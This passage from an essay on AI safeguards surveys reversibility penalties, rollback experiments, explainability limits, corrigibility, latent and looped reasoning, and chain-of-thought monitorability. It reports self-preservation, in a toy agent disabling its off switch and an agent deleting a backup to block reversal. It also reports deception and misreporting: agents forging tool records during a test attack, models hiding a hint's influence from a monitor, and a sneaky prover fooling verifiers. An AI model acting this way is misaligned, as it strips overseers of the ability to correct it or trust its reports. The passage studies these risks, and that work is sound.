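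In a house with two rooms and one vase, the agent can be in either room and the vase can be intact or broken, which makes four states. While the vase is intact, the agent can reach all four, because it could still break the vase later. Once the vase is broken, it can reach only two. The penalty for breaking the vase is therefore (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4, or 0.5. If β is 10, the agent loses 5 points for breaking it. If walking around the vase loses the agent only 2 points, it will walk around. If an omelette earns it 50 points, it will still break an egg despite the same 5-point penalty, as its owner would want.

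Earlier methods penalized an agent only for losing the ability to return to the baseline. Under such a rule, an agent that has broken one vase has already received the full penalty and has no reason to spare the next. Relative reachability increases the penalty with each vase broken, but by less each time. With two vases in the house, the penalty is 0.5 for breaking one and 0.75 for breaking both. With ten vases, the penalty for breaking all of them is 0.999, and the tenth adds only about 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people care about, but someone would have to choose the weights or teach them to the agent.

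The penalty also depends heavily on the baseline. The natural choice is the state of the world when the agent started work. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a small simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. The agent has to reach a certain square, which it can do just as quickly without touching the dish. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the penalty counts it as damage, and the agent learned to take the dish off the belt. An agent trained with no penalty usually left the dish alone. An office agent with the same fault might stop a colleague from deleting an old draft.

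Using a world in which the agent never acted as the baseline solves that problem, because the customer eats the sushi there too, but it creates a different one. In another test, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. In the baseline, the vase breaks. Some versions of the penalty count the steps needed to reach each state. When the vase is safe on the floor, the states in which it is broken are several steps further away than in the baseline, and these versions penalize the agent for that. So the agent learned to take the vase off the belt, collect the points and put the vase back on the belt, where it broke.

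The proposed fix compares the world with how it would be if the agent had skipped only its most recent action. The agent is then penalized for each action once, when it takes it, and gains nothing by reversing a good result later. Some damage is delayed, as when an agent puts a vase on the belt and it breaks two steps later. To catch this, the researchers simulate both worlds forward, with the agent doing nothing further in either, and compare the results. With this baseline, relative reachability produced the desired behaviour in the sushi and vase tests, and in a third test where the agent had to avoid pushing a box into a corner.

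Krakovna and colleagues describe remaining faults. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing for a moment would cause a crash. The crash would spill the coffee in the car, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling it. The exact calculation is also impractical outside tiny worlds, because it compares every pair of states and needs a simulator to work out what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. A world with only 30 on-off switches has over a billion states and more than a billion billion pairs.

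In another test world, the agent could disable its own off switch. Some versions of relative reachability led it to do so when the baseline was a world in which the agent never acts. An agent that learns to keep its own options open may therefore still prevent people from stopping it.

### Rollback in two toy worlds

Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, combined a penalty for hard-to-reverse actions with an undo and tested each separately. They began with Q-learning, a standard method in which the agent keeps a table estimating the total score each action will lead to in each situation. Their undo compares the result of a move with the estimate in the table. If the result looks at least three times as bad as expected, the simulator puts the agent back where it was before the move. For example, it would put back an agent that expected a total of −10 and now faces −100.

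The researchers used two simple worlds that are common in teaching and testing. In Cliff Walking, the agent crosses a grid of 48 squares beside a cliff. It loses 1 point for each move and 100 for a fall, which returns it to the start. In Taxi, the agent drives around a grid of 25 squares to collect and deliver a passenger. It loses 1 point for each move and 10 for an illegal pick-up or drop-off, and gains 20 for a delivery. The researchers ran each version of the agent for 100,000 episodes in each world.

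| Version of the agent | Cliff: average score | Cliff: falls per episode | Taxi: average score | Taxi: illegal acts per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Q-learning | −399.8 | 2.209 | −1,652.9 | 110.217 |
| Penalty only | −427.5 | 2.378 | −1,686.1 | 111.805 |
| Rollback only | −174.9 | 0.004 | −551.8 | 0.033 |
| Penalty and rollback | −179.8 | 0.004 | −567.1 | 0.069 |

The combined version cut falls by 99.8% and illegal acts by 99.9%. Rollback accounts for all of the reduction, because rollback alone scored slightly better than the combined version in both worlds, while the penalty alone did worse than plain Q-learning.

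One likely reason is that the penalty estimates how often the agent did return to a square within a few moves, whereas relative reachability measures whether it could. A taxi driving straight to its passenger has no reason to turn back, so the penalty treats a harmless trip as hard to reverse. In the cliff world, a fall from the starting square puts the agent back on that square, which can make the worst available move look reversible. Sorstkins and colleagues also blame frequent resets and harmless loops for distorting the penalty. Their result is a reason to distrust crude estimates of reversibility, but it doesn't show that a better estimate would fail.

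The fall of over 99% is also less impressive than it sounds. In Taxi, the combined version needed 111.5 rollbacks per episode, almost exactly the number of illegal acts that plain Q-learning committed. It seems to have kept attempting forbidden moves, which the simulator then cancelled. The agent also appears to have received no penalty for the cancelled moves. It made about 699 moves per episode, including the 111.5 that the simulator undid. If each of the other moves lost one point and the delivery earned roughly 20, the total matches the reported score of −567. The agent did not become better at the job itself, since it took slightly more moves than plain Q-learning and completed 98.5% of its deliveries instead of 99.4%. In the cliff world, the shortest safe route takes 13 moves, and both plain Q-learning and the combined version averaged more than 180.

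Sorstkins and colleagues say that their results may not carry over to more complex systems, and that the method needs a safe way to return to the previous state, which can be hard to provide outside a simulation. They also had to tune the method separately for each world. In both worlds, the reset was immediate, complete and free, and there was nobody else to affect before it happened. A bank couldn't count on any of that. If its agent attempted 111 forbidden transfers during one job, the bank would have to block each one or get the money back before anyone spent it.

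## The case that a more capable system outruns both safeguards

Critics doubt that either safeguard would work on an AI much more capable than the people in charge of it. The language constraint helps only if somebody can understand what the system writes, and the system would also have to leave the undo mechanism working. Yampolskiy shares these doubts, even though he recommends both safeguards.

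### Why a complete explanation may be out of reach

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) makes two related claims about advanced AI. The first, unexplainability, is that some of its decisions cannot be explained in a way that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. The second, incomprehensibility, is that for some decisions, no human could completely understand a 100% accurate explanation.

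Yampolskiy supports the claim of unexplainability with an argument from data compression. A useful explanation has to be simpler than the whole model, but a fully accurate one has to keep everything relevant to the decision. An explanation that does both resembles lossless compression, which makes a file smaller while allowing the original to be recovered exactly. No lossless method can shorten every file. There are 1,024 ten-digit strings of ones and zeros but only 1,023 shorter strings (counting the empty one), so at least one ten-digit string can't have a shorter code of its own. Yampolskiy infers that some decisions have no shorter accurate explanation either. An AI that limited itself to decisions it can explain would sometimes have to pass over a better one.

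His argument for incomprehensibility starts from the idea that a perfect explanation of a decision would prove it right. For example, a chess program could justify sacrificing its queen by showing that this forces checkmate in 12 moves. Other proofs may be too long for people to read or too complex for them to grasp. He suggests that any concept requiring an IQ above 250 is beyond people, because nobody has ever tested that high, and that the practical limit may be much lower. Making the model readable wouldn't solve this. A programmer could in principle convert a neural network into an enormous list of "if" statements, but that would make it "human-readable not human-understandable".

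The counting argument is correct but shows little about real decisions, because the strings that resist compression have no pattern, and a model learns by finding patterns. The IQ threshold is even weaker, because IQ scores rank people against each other and don't measure how hard a concept is. Yampolskiy also has a simpler argument that doesn't rely on either. A decision that depends on billions of weights involves far more than anyone could read, so any explanation people can follow leaves most of it out. This is enough to show that a readable explanation from a superior system would usually be a simplification.

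### How much an overseer needs to understand

People can often oversee a decision without understanding it completely. Suppose an AI draws up a hospital's staff rota after comparing billions of possibilities. The manager can't tell why a particular nurse works on Tuesday, but she can check that every ward has enough staff and that nobody works more than 48 hours a week. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. For example, finding two numbers that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but multiplying 83 by 97 to check that they do takes very little.

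These checks cover only what somebody thought to check. The rota could meet every rule and still drive away the hospital's best nurses.

Deception is a bigger problem than simplification. Yampolskiy expects advanced AIs to be able to tell highly believable lies, tailored to the listener's mental capacity. A deceptive system that had to shorten its explanation would leave out whatever would make the reader object, rather than what mattered least to the reader. This is a good reason not to rely on an AI's explanation of itself, but it doesn't rule out checks that ignore the explanation, such as looking at which files the AI opened.

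Yampolskiy was also writing before today's reasoning models, and his argument is about explanations of a decision. A chain of thought is partly the reasoning that produces the decision, at least on tasks the model can't do without writing, so a monitor can learn from it without a complete summary of the model's weights. A much more capable system might still write notes that no reader could follow, but the compression argument doesn't show that it would.

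Yampolskiy might reply that this helps only with weaker systems. *On Controllability of AI* deals with the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and leaves easier cases to future work. It accepts that a noughts-and-crosses program is fully controllable and explainable. But it argues that progress will eventually force people to face the worst case, that they will get only one chance at it, and that for existential risks "there is no such thing as partial safety".

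People either survive or don't, but a safeguard can still change the probability that they do. With a 1% chance of catastrophe every year, the chance of at least one in a century is about 63%. If a safeguard halves the yearly chance, the figure falls to about 39%. This is still far too high, which supports Yampolskiy's view that such safeguards are no solution. But the reduction supports his later advice to use them anyway, because a society that avoids catastrophe for longer has more time to find something better.

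### New words for machine concepts

If existing words can't express what a model has learned, people could invent new ones. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, assume that people and machines have different concepts. They want new words for human concepts that machines need to learn and for machine concepts that people need to learn. They accept that a long description in ordinary words might be enough to express any concept. But someone without the word "house" would have to repeat the description every time, and couldn't easily form a word like "houseboat".

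Their best evidence comes from chess. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that the program AlphaZero used and people did not, then taught some of them to four grandmasters, all of whom had won a world championship title. So people can learn at least some of the concepts a superhuman system uses. The test favoured this result, though, because the researchers looked specifically for concepts they could teach, and their pupils were among the best players in the world.

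Hewitt and colleagues also added new words to a language model's vocabulary by training a vector for each word while leaving the model's weights unchanged. One word controlled the length of an answer and another its variety. A third stood for a good answer by the model's own standards, so people could use it in a prompt to see what kind of answer the model produced.

Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that people can have a word for a concept without understanding it. If a model wrote that a plan was "good" in its own sense, a monitor would know which concept the model was using but might not know what the concept covered. Hewitt and colleagues also expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines become more capable.

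A language constraint that allowed only ordinary English would exclude new words. A looser one would need a dictionary, and someone would have to test whether the model used each word as defined. Otherwise the new words could become a private code.

### Training a model to be easier to check

Developers can also train a model to write in a way that people can check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Yining Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2024, in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, using school mathematics problems. They trained a small model, the verifier, to judge whether a solution was correct, and then trained a larger model, the prover, in two roles. The prover earned rewards for solutions that the verifier accepted, which had to be correct in its helpful role and wrong in its sneaky role. The researchers then retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution and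 repeated the process.

Rewarding the prover only for correct answers made its solutions harder for people with limited time to check. With the prover-verifier game, people became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions as training went on, even though the training used a small model as the judge instead of a person. But people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. Training that makes an honest model clearer can therefore also make a dishonest one more convincing.

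The model trained to write checkable solutions also solved fewer problems than the one trained only to be right, a loss the researchers called a "legibility tax". They suggested that one model could solve the problem and another could rewrite the solution for the reader. That might reduce the loss, but the rewritten argument might differ from the one the first model used. Training the solver's own reasoning to look clear instead would go against the advice to keep the chain of thought out of the training score.

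### The 722 mathematics manuscripts

Mathematics has since provided a much larger test of whether people can keep up with readable text. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, written largely by a model it had not released. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

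Reading the manuscripts takes longer. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 related to his field. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he thought only seven were relevant and found only one with a formal, computer-checked proof. ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it immediately.

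It isn't clear that any of this involves ideas beyond human understanding, which is what Yampolskiy's argument is about. Some of the manuscripts are just badly written. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). One of the most important results concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how the prime numbers are spaced. The 199-page paper proves that the function has no zeros in a region nobody had been able to rule out. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, note that the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Human experts have since worked through that proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), which contrasts it with other recent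 AI proofs. So far, the main shortage seems to be of expert time.

OpenAI also published many of the proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the results have a complete Lean proof. If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the definitions and assumptions in the code, and people can know this without trusting the model or following its reasoning.

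Lean can't check whether the formal statement is the one mathematicians care about. Suppose someone means to prove a claim about all whole numbers above zero but types "below zero", in a part of Lean where numbers start at zero. No such numbers exist, so the claim is trivially true and Lean accepts it. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. They were less worried about the zeta result. Its statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function from Lean's standard mathematical library, and a separate project had already repeated the check.

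A Lean proof may also differ from the paper that accompanies it. In September, OpenAI published an earlier result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, people can read and understand the paper without learning why the computer-checked proof works.

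The results without a Lean proof depend on ordinary checking. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because one contained a sign error and the other two relied on that manuscript. OpenAI also revised 14 others. It credits its own internal audit with finding the mistakes, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae, relying on Scientific American, credits outside experts.

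More errors could spread in the same way. A 62-page manuscript on whether a computer can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions relies on two other new results from the same release. Nobody had confirmed either result when Leech and colleagues wrote. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable, but expects some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

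In late November, OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, had not yet passed review, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, said that the result had simplified his work but that he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof. Researchers can therefore come to depend on an AI's result before they understand it, which would make it more disruptive to withdraw the result later.

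A proof announced on 20 November shows even more clearly that people can confirm a result is correct without understanding it. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement of exactly where the important zeros of the zeta function lie. He released 17 million lines of Lean and no ordinary paper. A person reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to finish. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, independent mathematicians announced on 21 November that several proof-checking programs had accepted every step.

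This is strong evidence that people can usefully check things they don't understand. But it depends on having an exact statement to check, such as the Riemann hypothesis. "This rota is good for the hospital" and "this agent's plan is safe" are not exact statements.

### Why an agent might resist being reversed

People may also be able to stop or repair a system that they don't understand. A hospital, for example, can go back to its old rota without knowing why the new one failed. Andrew Critch and David Krueger's 2020 report *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, known as ARCHES, separates comprehension, which is understanding how a system works and what it will do, from control, which is the ability to keep or regain control of a situation. *On Controllability of AI* lists this definition of control, including the detail that control matters especially when people have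 failed to understand or instruct the system in the normal way.

Undo works only if the AI doesn't interfere with it. The 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, by Nate Soares and colleagues, calls an AI corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it, even though an agent with a goal normally has a reason to resist.

Suppose an agent earns 100 points for moving a company's records to a new database, but there is a 10% chance that the staff will dislike the result and restore the old records, in which case it earns nothing. Its expected score is 90. If it deletes the backup, it loses 1 point but nobody can reverse its work, so its expected score rises to 99. An agent that cares only about its score will delete the backup, even if it has no fear and no desire to survive.

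The company could try paying the agent when the staff reverse its work:

- If it pays 50 points, the agent can expect 95 points with the backup in place, so it still does better by deleting it.
- If it pays 120 points, the agent does better when the staff reverse its work, so it may make mistakes on purpose.
- If it pays exactly 100 points, the agent has no reason to delete the backup or to provoke a reversal. It also has no reason to spend even 1 point on keeping the backup working, or on making sure that any program it writes will leave the backup alone.

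Soares and colleagues analysed more careful versions of this idea for an agent with a shutdown button. They wanted an agent that would shut down safely when someone pressed the button, would not try to prevent or cause a press, and would pass this behaviour on to any system it built. They could not show that any proposal they examined met all these requirements, and they called the problem "wide-open".

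This doesn't show that every AI will resist. The agent must have information about the backup, predict that a reversal would lower its score, and pursue the score consistently enough to act on that prediction. Developers can also make interference less worthwhile, as Fokou tries to do by storing snapshots where the agent can't alter them. If deleting the backup lowers the score by 20 points instead of 1, the agent can expect only 80 points from deleting it and does better by leaving it alone.

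A more capable agent may find an easier way to defeat an undo mechanism. It might discover a flaw in the storage system or persuade an administrator that the backup is no longer needed. It could also leave the backup alone and finish the work before anyone has time to object. Developers therefore can't assume that a mechanism that worked on one model will work on its successor. A monitor may catch a plan to disable the mechanism if the agent has to write the plan in words the monitor can understand.

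### Whether people can afford slow, reversible AI

Undo could still prevent much of the harm from systems that don't resist it, particularly if they act slowly enough for people to check their work. AI safety researchers disagree about whether such checking is affordable. If an agent does 10,000 jobs a day and a person needs five minutes to check each one, the company would need about 104 full-time checkers. A competitor that skipped the checks could charge much less, and some jobs are valuable only if the agent does them quickly or makes a lasting change.

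Supporters of slow, reversible action reply that people could check everything at first, then check less as the agent proved reliable on simple jobs. If the company checked only 2% of the jobs, it would need about two people to do the checking. Supporters expect the loss of competitiveness to be modest and worth accepting.

Sceptics worry about rare failures. If the agent does 10,000 jobs a day and makes a disastrous mistake once in every 100,000, it will make one about every ten days. Someone checking a random 2% of the jobs would find one about every 500 days. The agent could therefore earn the company's trust while making the mistakes that matter most. If one of those mistakes could kill a great many people, preventing 95% of the agent's errors might hardly reduce the danger.

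They also disagree about whether undo makes it easier to tell an AI what people want. It can help with ordinary misunderstandings, because people can reverse the result and give a clearer instruction. But a developer who has trained the agent on a million attempts may not learn much from another hundred corrections, although corrections from real work might be more informative. People can also correct only the mistakes they recognise. Even an instruction to take only reversible actions needs interpreting. An agent might treat sending an email as reversible because it can send a second one.

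Supporters hope to use a first system that avoids 95% of the problems to help design one that avoids 99%. Sceptics think progress could stall at 96% or 97%, because a system that misunderstands people in a few cases may also misunderstand the request to fix those cases. Both sides can accept that slow and reversible action would make AI somewhat less dangerous. They disagree mainly about whether people could try again after the remaining failures.

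One suggested compromise is to have a slow, inventive AI write a strategy in language that people could check, and have fast, predictable programs carry it out. Financial markets already allow automated trading too fast for anyone to supervise, with automatic halts if prices move too far. But even a simple program that follows its rules exactly can have surprising effects. The designers of the trading halts also knew to watch for sudden price movements, a danger that markets could survive.

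## The case for letting AI reason without words

Writing out a strategy in language that people can check takes time, and the drawbacks of a language constraint may outweigh its benefits. A written token carries at most about 17 bits. The vector a model uses to produce that token might contain 8,192 numbers of 16 bits each, or about 131,000 bits, which is more than 7,000 times as much. Much of that information is probably irrelevant to the task, which would make the useful difference smaller.

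Writing is also slow, because every token takes a full pass through the model's layers. If an agent writes 2,000 tokens while planning a delivery route, it makes 2,000 passes one after another. Many of those passes produce words like "the" and "so", which keep the sentence grammatical but do little to plan the route. The customer waits and pays for all 2,000.

A language constraint may also preserve readable text that leaves out the model's real reasons. If so, developers might do better to limit how much a model can compute between one word and the next, or to learn to read the model's internal vectors.

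### Feeding a vector back instead of a word

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced an early and influential method for reasoning in vectors. They called it Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". It changes what happens at the end of each pass:

1. The model reads the question and runs it through all its layers, as usual.
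2. The last layer produces a vector. An ordinary model would now use it to choose a token and write that down.
3. Coconut skips that step and feeds the vector itself into the first layer, where the next word would normally go.
4. The model repeats this for several rounds, then goes back to writing words and gives its answer.

A model searching for a way through a maze might assign a 50% chance to the left path being correct, 30% to the middle and 20% to the right. If it writes "go left", it commits to that path and may have to backtrack. A vector can represent all three paths at once, so the model can follow them together and drop the ones that fail. Hao and colleagues report that Coconut learned to search this way. It beat written reasoning on some logic tasks that require a lot of search, and it offered a better trade-off between accuracy and computation.

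Written reasoning is useful to a monitor because a model can run only so many layers of computation before it has to write a readable word. Coconut removes that limit. In ten rounds of hidden reasoning, a 100-layer model can work through 1,000 layers without writing anything readable.

Researchers have mostly studied the method in small models. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reproduced Coconut in three models, the largest with about four billion weights. Training is the main obstacle, according to Astral Codex Ten. Human writing contains plenty of examples of reasoning in words but none of reasoning in vectors. A related method, CODI, works around the lack of examples by training the model to match its vectors at certain steps to those of a model that reasons in words. That helps with tasks people already know how to write out, but it gives the model less opportunity to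 find ways of thinking that words can't express.

### Running the same layers again

Recurrent depth is a more cautious change. Jonas Geiping and colleagues tried it in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), with a model of 3.5 billion weights. The model works like this:

1. It runs the text through a few opening layers once.
2. It sends the result through a block of middle layers, then sends the output of that block through the same block again. It can do this many times.
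3. It runs the final result through a few closing layers, writes one token and starts again on the longer text.

A looped model has to stop looping and write a token after a set number of loops, whereas Coconut can carry a line of thought from one pass to the next without writing anything.

Looping still adds a lot of hidden depth. The 100-layer model in the earlier example can do one step of a task in each layer, so if it runs through all its layers four times before writing a token, it can do 400 steps. By Sheffield and colleagues' formula, the depth between two tokens rises from 8,600 operations to 34,400. A task of 1,000 dependent steps needs three of these longer passes instead of ten ordinary ones. Intermediate results can go through text as few as two times instead of nine, so a monitor would have far fewer chances to notice a plan.

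The increase is much smaller if only some of the layers repeat. If the model loops through 20 of its 100 layers four times and uses the other 80 once, it has an effective depth of 160 layers. So the number of loops means little unless the developer also discloses how many layers each loop includes.

Looping appeals to developers because it can improve a model's performance without adding weights, which take up expensive memory. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, a post from September 2026, quotes an estimate that running a block twice made a model perform like one with 1.38 times as many weights. The saving in computing power is less clear. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model …*, writes that looped models can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, but he doesn't name the studies. Each extra loop needs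 about as much arithmetic as an extra set of layers would, so any saving has to come from using a smaller model.

Adding loops also has limits. A new layer gives a model more room for knowledge, while a loop only lets it reapply what it already knows. Astral Codex Ten compares adding loops to giving a mathematician more time instead of hiring a better one. On a fixed budget, a model that spends more computing on each token can write fewer tokens, which gives developers a commercial reason to keep the number of loops low and let the model continue to write down its reasoning.

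### Messages between agents

Agents that work together could save even more by exchanging vectors. Suppose one agent has read 40 contracts and has to tell another what it found. A 700-token summary takes 700 passes to write and carries at most about 12,000 bits. A single vector could hold ten times as much, and the first agent could produce it in one pass. The second agent would have to be able to use the vector, which should be easiest if both are copies of the same model.

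*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* mentions a long-standing suspicion that large groups of agents can communicate more easily in vectors than in readable English. If that is right, developers will be more tempted to drop the language constraint as they train more agents to work in groups. But according to the post, this probably doesn't explain the interest in looped models. A loop runs inside one agent and ends when that agent writes a token, so it doesn't give the agent a new way to communicate with other agents.

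Vector messages would also remove a record that people need after something goes wrong. An investigator can read text messages to find out which agent proposed an attack and which ones agreed to it, but vector messages would show only which agent sent numbers to which.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

The argument about hidden reasoning became public on 1 September 2026, when The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra. According to Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, the report's source was an anonymous person who knew about Astra's development. ("Neuralese" is a common name for reasoning in vectors.) Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research, said that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety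 to date".

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the company's leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", which OpenAI released in 2023. He did not deny that Astra used loops, and Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited them to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki promised more details of the design later, but did not specify the number of loops or which layers repeat. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* guesses three or four loops.

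Some of the coverage overstated the change. A looped model can still write a chain of thought, and OpenAI said it was monitoring Astra's. Kahn wrote that the only natural language a looped model produces is its final answer, but that would be true only of a model that did all its reasoning in loops.

Pachocki argues that a model's depth matters more than how a developer achieves it. A model that runs 32 layers twice has the same depth as one that runs 64 different layers once, so there is no obvious reason why it should be harder to monitor. Developers have been adding layers for years without causing much alarm. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with 48 layers for GPT-2, 96 for GPT-3, and supposed figures of 120 for GPT-4 and 180 for Astra. A ban on loops would forbid the looped version of a 180-layer model but allow the ordinary one, even though both could do the same amount of hidden computation.

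Greenblatt welcomed the disclosure but thought it left out what mattered most. Pachocki had described Astra's current depth, and Greenblatt worried that OpenAI might have a "dial" set low that it could easily turn up. He asked whether OpenAI could run Astra with many more loops after little or no extra training, whether Astra was already unusually good at reasoning without writing, and whether the design would make it natural to add far more depth in the next model. An ordinary transformer has no such dial, because adding layers usually means training a deeper model, which is slow and expensive. The worry is realistic, because Geiping's model averaged 32 loops in training and its developers could run it with 64 afterwards.

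Even a twofold increase in depth could much more than double what a model can do unseen. The post's author had worked on a study of how long a task a model can complete without a chain of thought, measured by how long the task takes a person. That length doubled when the number of layers rose by a factor of only 1.3. At that rate, doubling the layers would make the length about six times as great. The author says the 1.3 figure is uncertain, since models with more layers also differ in other ways, and expects a repeated layer to help less than a new one.

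Researchers also disagree about how much depth is dangerous. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, had earlier suggested that a model still relies mainly on text if it performs fewer than 100,000 operations in a row between readable tokens. He counts operations much more coarsely than Sheffield and colleagues do. By his count, one pass of GPT-3 takes about 400 operations, so the model could loop about 250 times before reaching that limit. Geoffrey Irving, another researcher, thinks limits that loose are worthless. Specialists in the mathematics of computation told him, when he asked, that a limit on depth achieves little unless it is very low.

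How much hidden reasoning an agent needs also depends on what it is trying to hide. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test, and some of them forged records of the tools they had used. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* points out that, between writing one word and the next, an agent only has to work out how to fake a record, not plan a whole escape. It can then use the faked record to do more thinking where nobody is looking. The paper suggests that twice GPT-4's depth is probably not enough to do this reliably, but that ten or twenty times might be. Both figures are guesses, but they show why a small increase in depth could be acceptable and a large one dangerous.

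Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, was more worried about other companies. "Even if OpenAI doesn't go further", he told Pachocki, "others might." He urged Pachocki to lead work on a common industry standard. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI навчила Astra думати інакше* (2026) repeats The Information's claim that people at Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also discussed the technique. Discussing it is not the same as using it, but a company that believes its rivals will add loops has a reason to add them first. TNW (2026) noted that people on both sides of the argument had signed the 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues that called for developers to preserve readable reasoning.

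OpenAI found Astra harder to monitor than its predecessor, but it has not shown how much of the change, if any, comes from the loops. Pachocki had said that monitorability was getting worse "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". A more capable model may make fewer mistakes and so have less to write down, whatever its design. The cleanest way to separate the two causes would be to train and compare two models that differ only in their loops. Without that comparison, neither Astra's lower monitorability nor Pachocki's explanation is strong evidence for or against recurrent depth.

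### Testing models with more loops

The best available test uses much smaller models. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, began with two looped models from ByteDance called Ouro, which have 1.4 billion and 2.6 billion weights. Ouro normally runs its layers four times. The researchers raised this to six or eight, the kind of increase Greenblatt was worried about, without changing the weights.

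The researchers gave the models eight kinds of task, each with a hint in the prompt. In five, the hint was the right answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three, it was a condition that the model should take into account. Another model then read the chain of thought and judged whether it openly relied on the hint. In some runs, the researchers told the model being tested to hide the hint's influence, or warned it that a monitor was looking for signs of that influence.

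The score adjusts for questions the model would have answered correctly anyway. Suppose a model gets a question right 20% of the time without the hint and 80% of the time with it. The hint accounts for 60 of those 80 percentage points, so a perfect monitor should trace at least 75% of the correct answers to the hint. If the monitor traces 45% of them, the score is 45/75, or 60%.

More loops made the models harder to monitor on three of the eight tasks, but only when the researchers told them to hide the hint or evade a monitor. These are the scores for the smaller Ouro model when told to hide the hint:

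| Task | Four loops | Eight loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

Scores on the other five tasks changed little or did not fall consistently. The models did not write noticeably less as the number of loops increased, and changes in accuracy did not explain the drop either.

In one logic puzzle, the model had to match five students with chapters of a philosophy book, using the user's guess without admitting it. With four loops, its output mentioned the guess 22 times and explicitly discussed how to reach the answer without appearing to rely on it. With six loops, it mentioned the guess six times, mostly as a check. With eight, it gave the same answer and never mentioned the guess. This is a single example that the researchers chose, but it shows how a monitor could lose evidence that a model relied on a user's guess.

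Running Ouro with more loops did not make it much better at the tasks. When told to hide the hint, the larger model got 76.1% of its answers right with four loops and 77.0% with eight. A company would have little reason to pay for twice the computing for that gain. A model trained to use eight loops might gain more, and might also become better or worse at hiding things, but this experiment can't show either.

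Wang and colleagues also compared another looped model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. In ordinary conditions, Nanbeige scored 81.4% on average, while the others scored between 67.2% and 76.9%. When told to hide the hint, it scored 78.8%, slightly below the best of the ordinary models. This supports Pachocki's claim that looping need not make a model hard to monitor. But the models also differed in their training data and abilities, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the loops. In a September 2026 post, Nick Kuhn and colleagues reported one setting where deep recurrent models were less robustly monitorable than ordinary ones.

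These models are all far less capable than Astra. The results favour limiting hidden depth over banning loops, and suggest that a developer should repeat its monitoring tests whenever it increases the number of loops.

### Reading the vectors directly

If people could read vectors, a model could reason in them without escaping its monitors. Anthropic has come closest to this with what it calls natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe. The method translates a vector into English and then tests the translation by trying to turn it back. It uses two copies of the model under study:

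1. The researchers take a vector from partway up the model while it is processing a particular token.
2. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives this vector in place of a word and writes a short description of it.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to produce the original vector.
4. The researchers measure the difference between the two vectors. They reward the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a close match, and they adjust the reconstructor to get closer next time.

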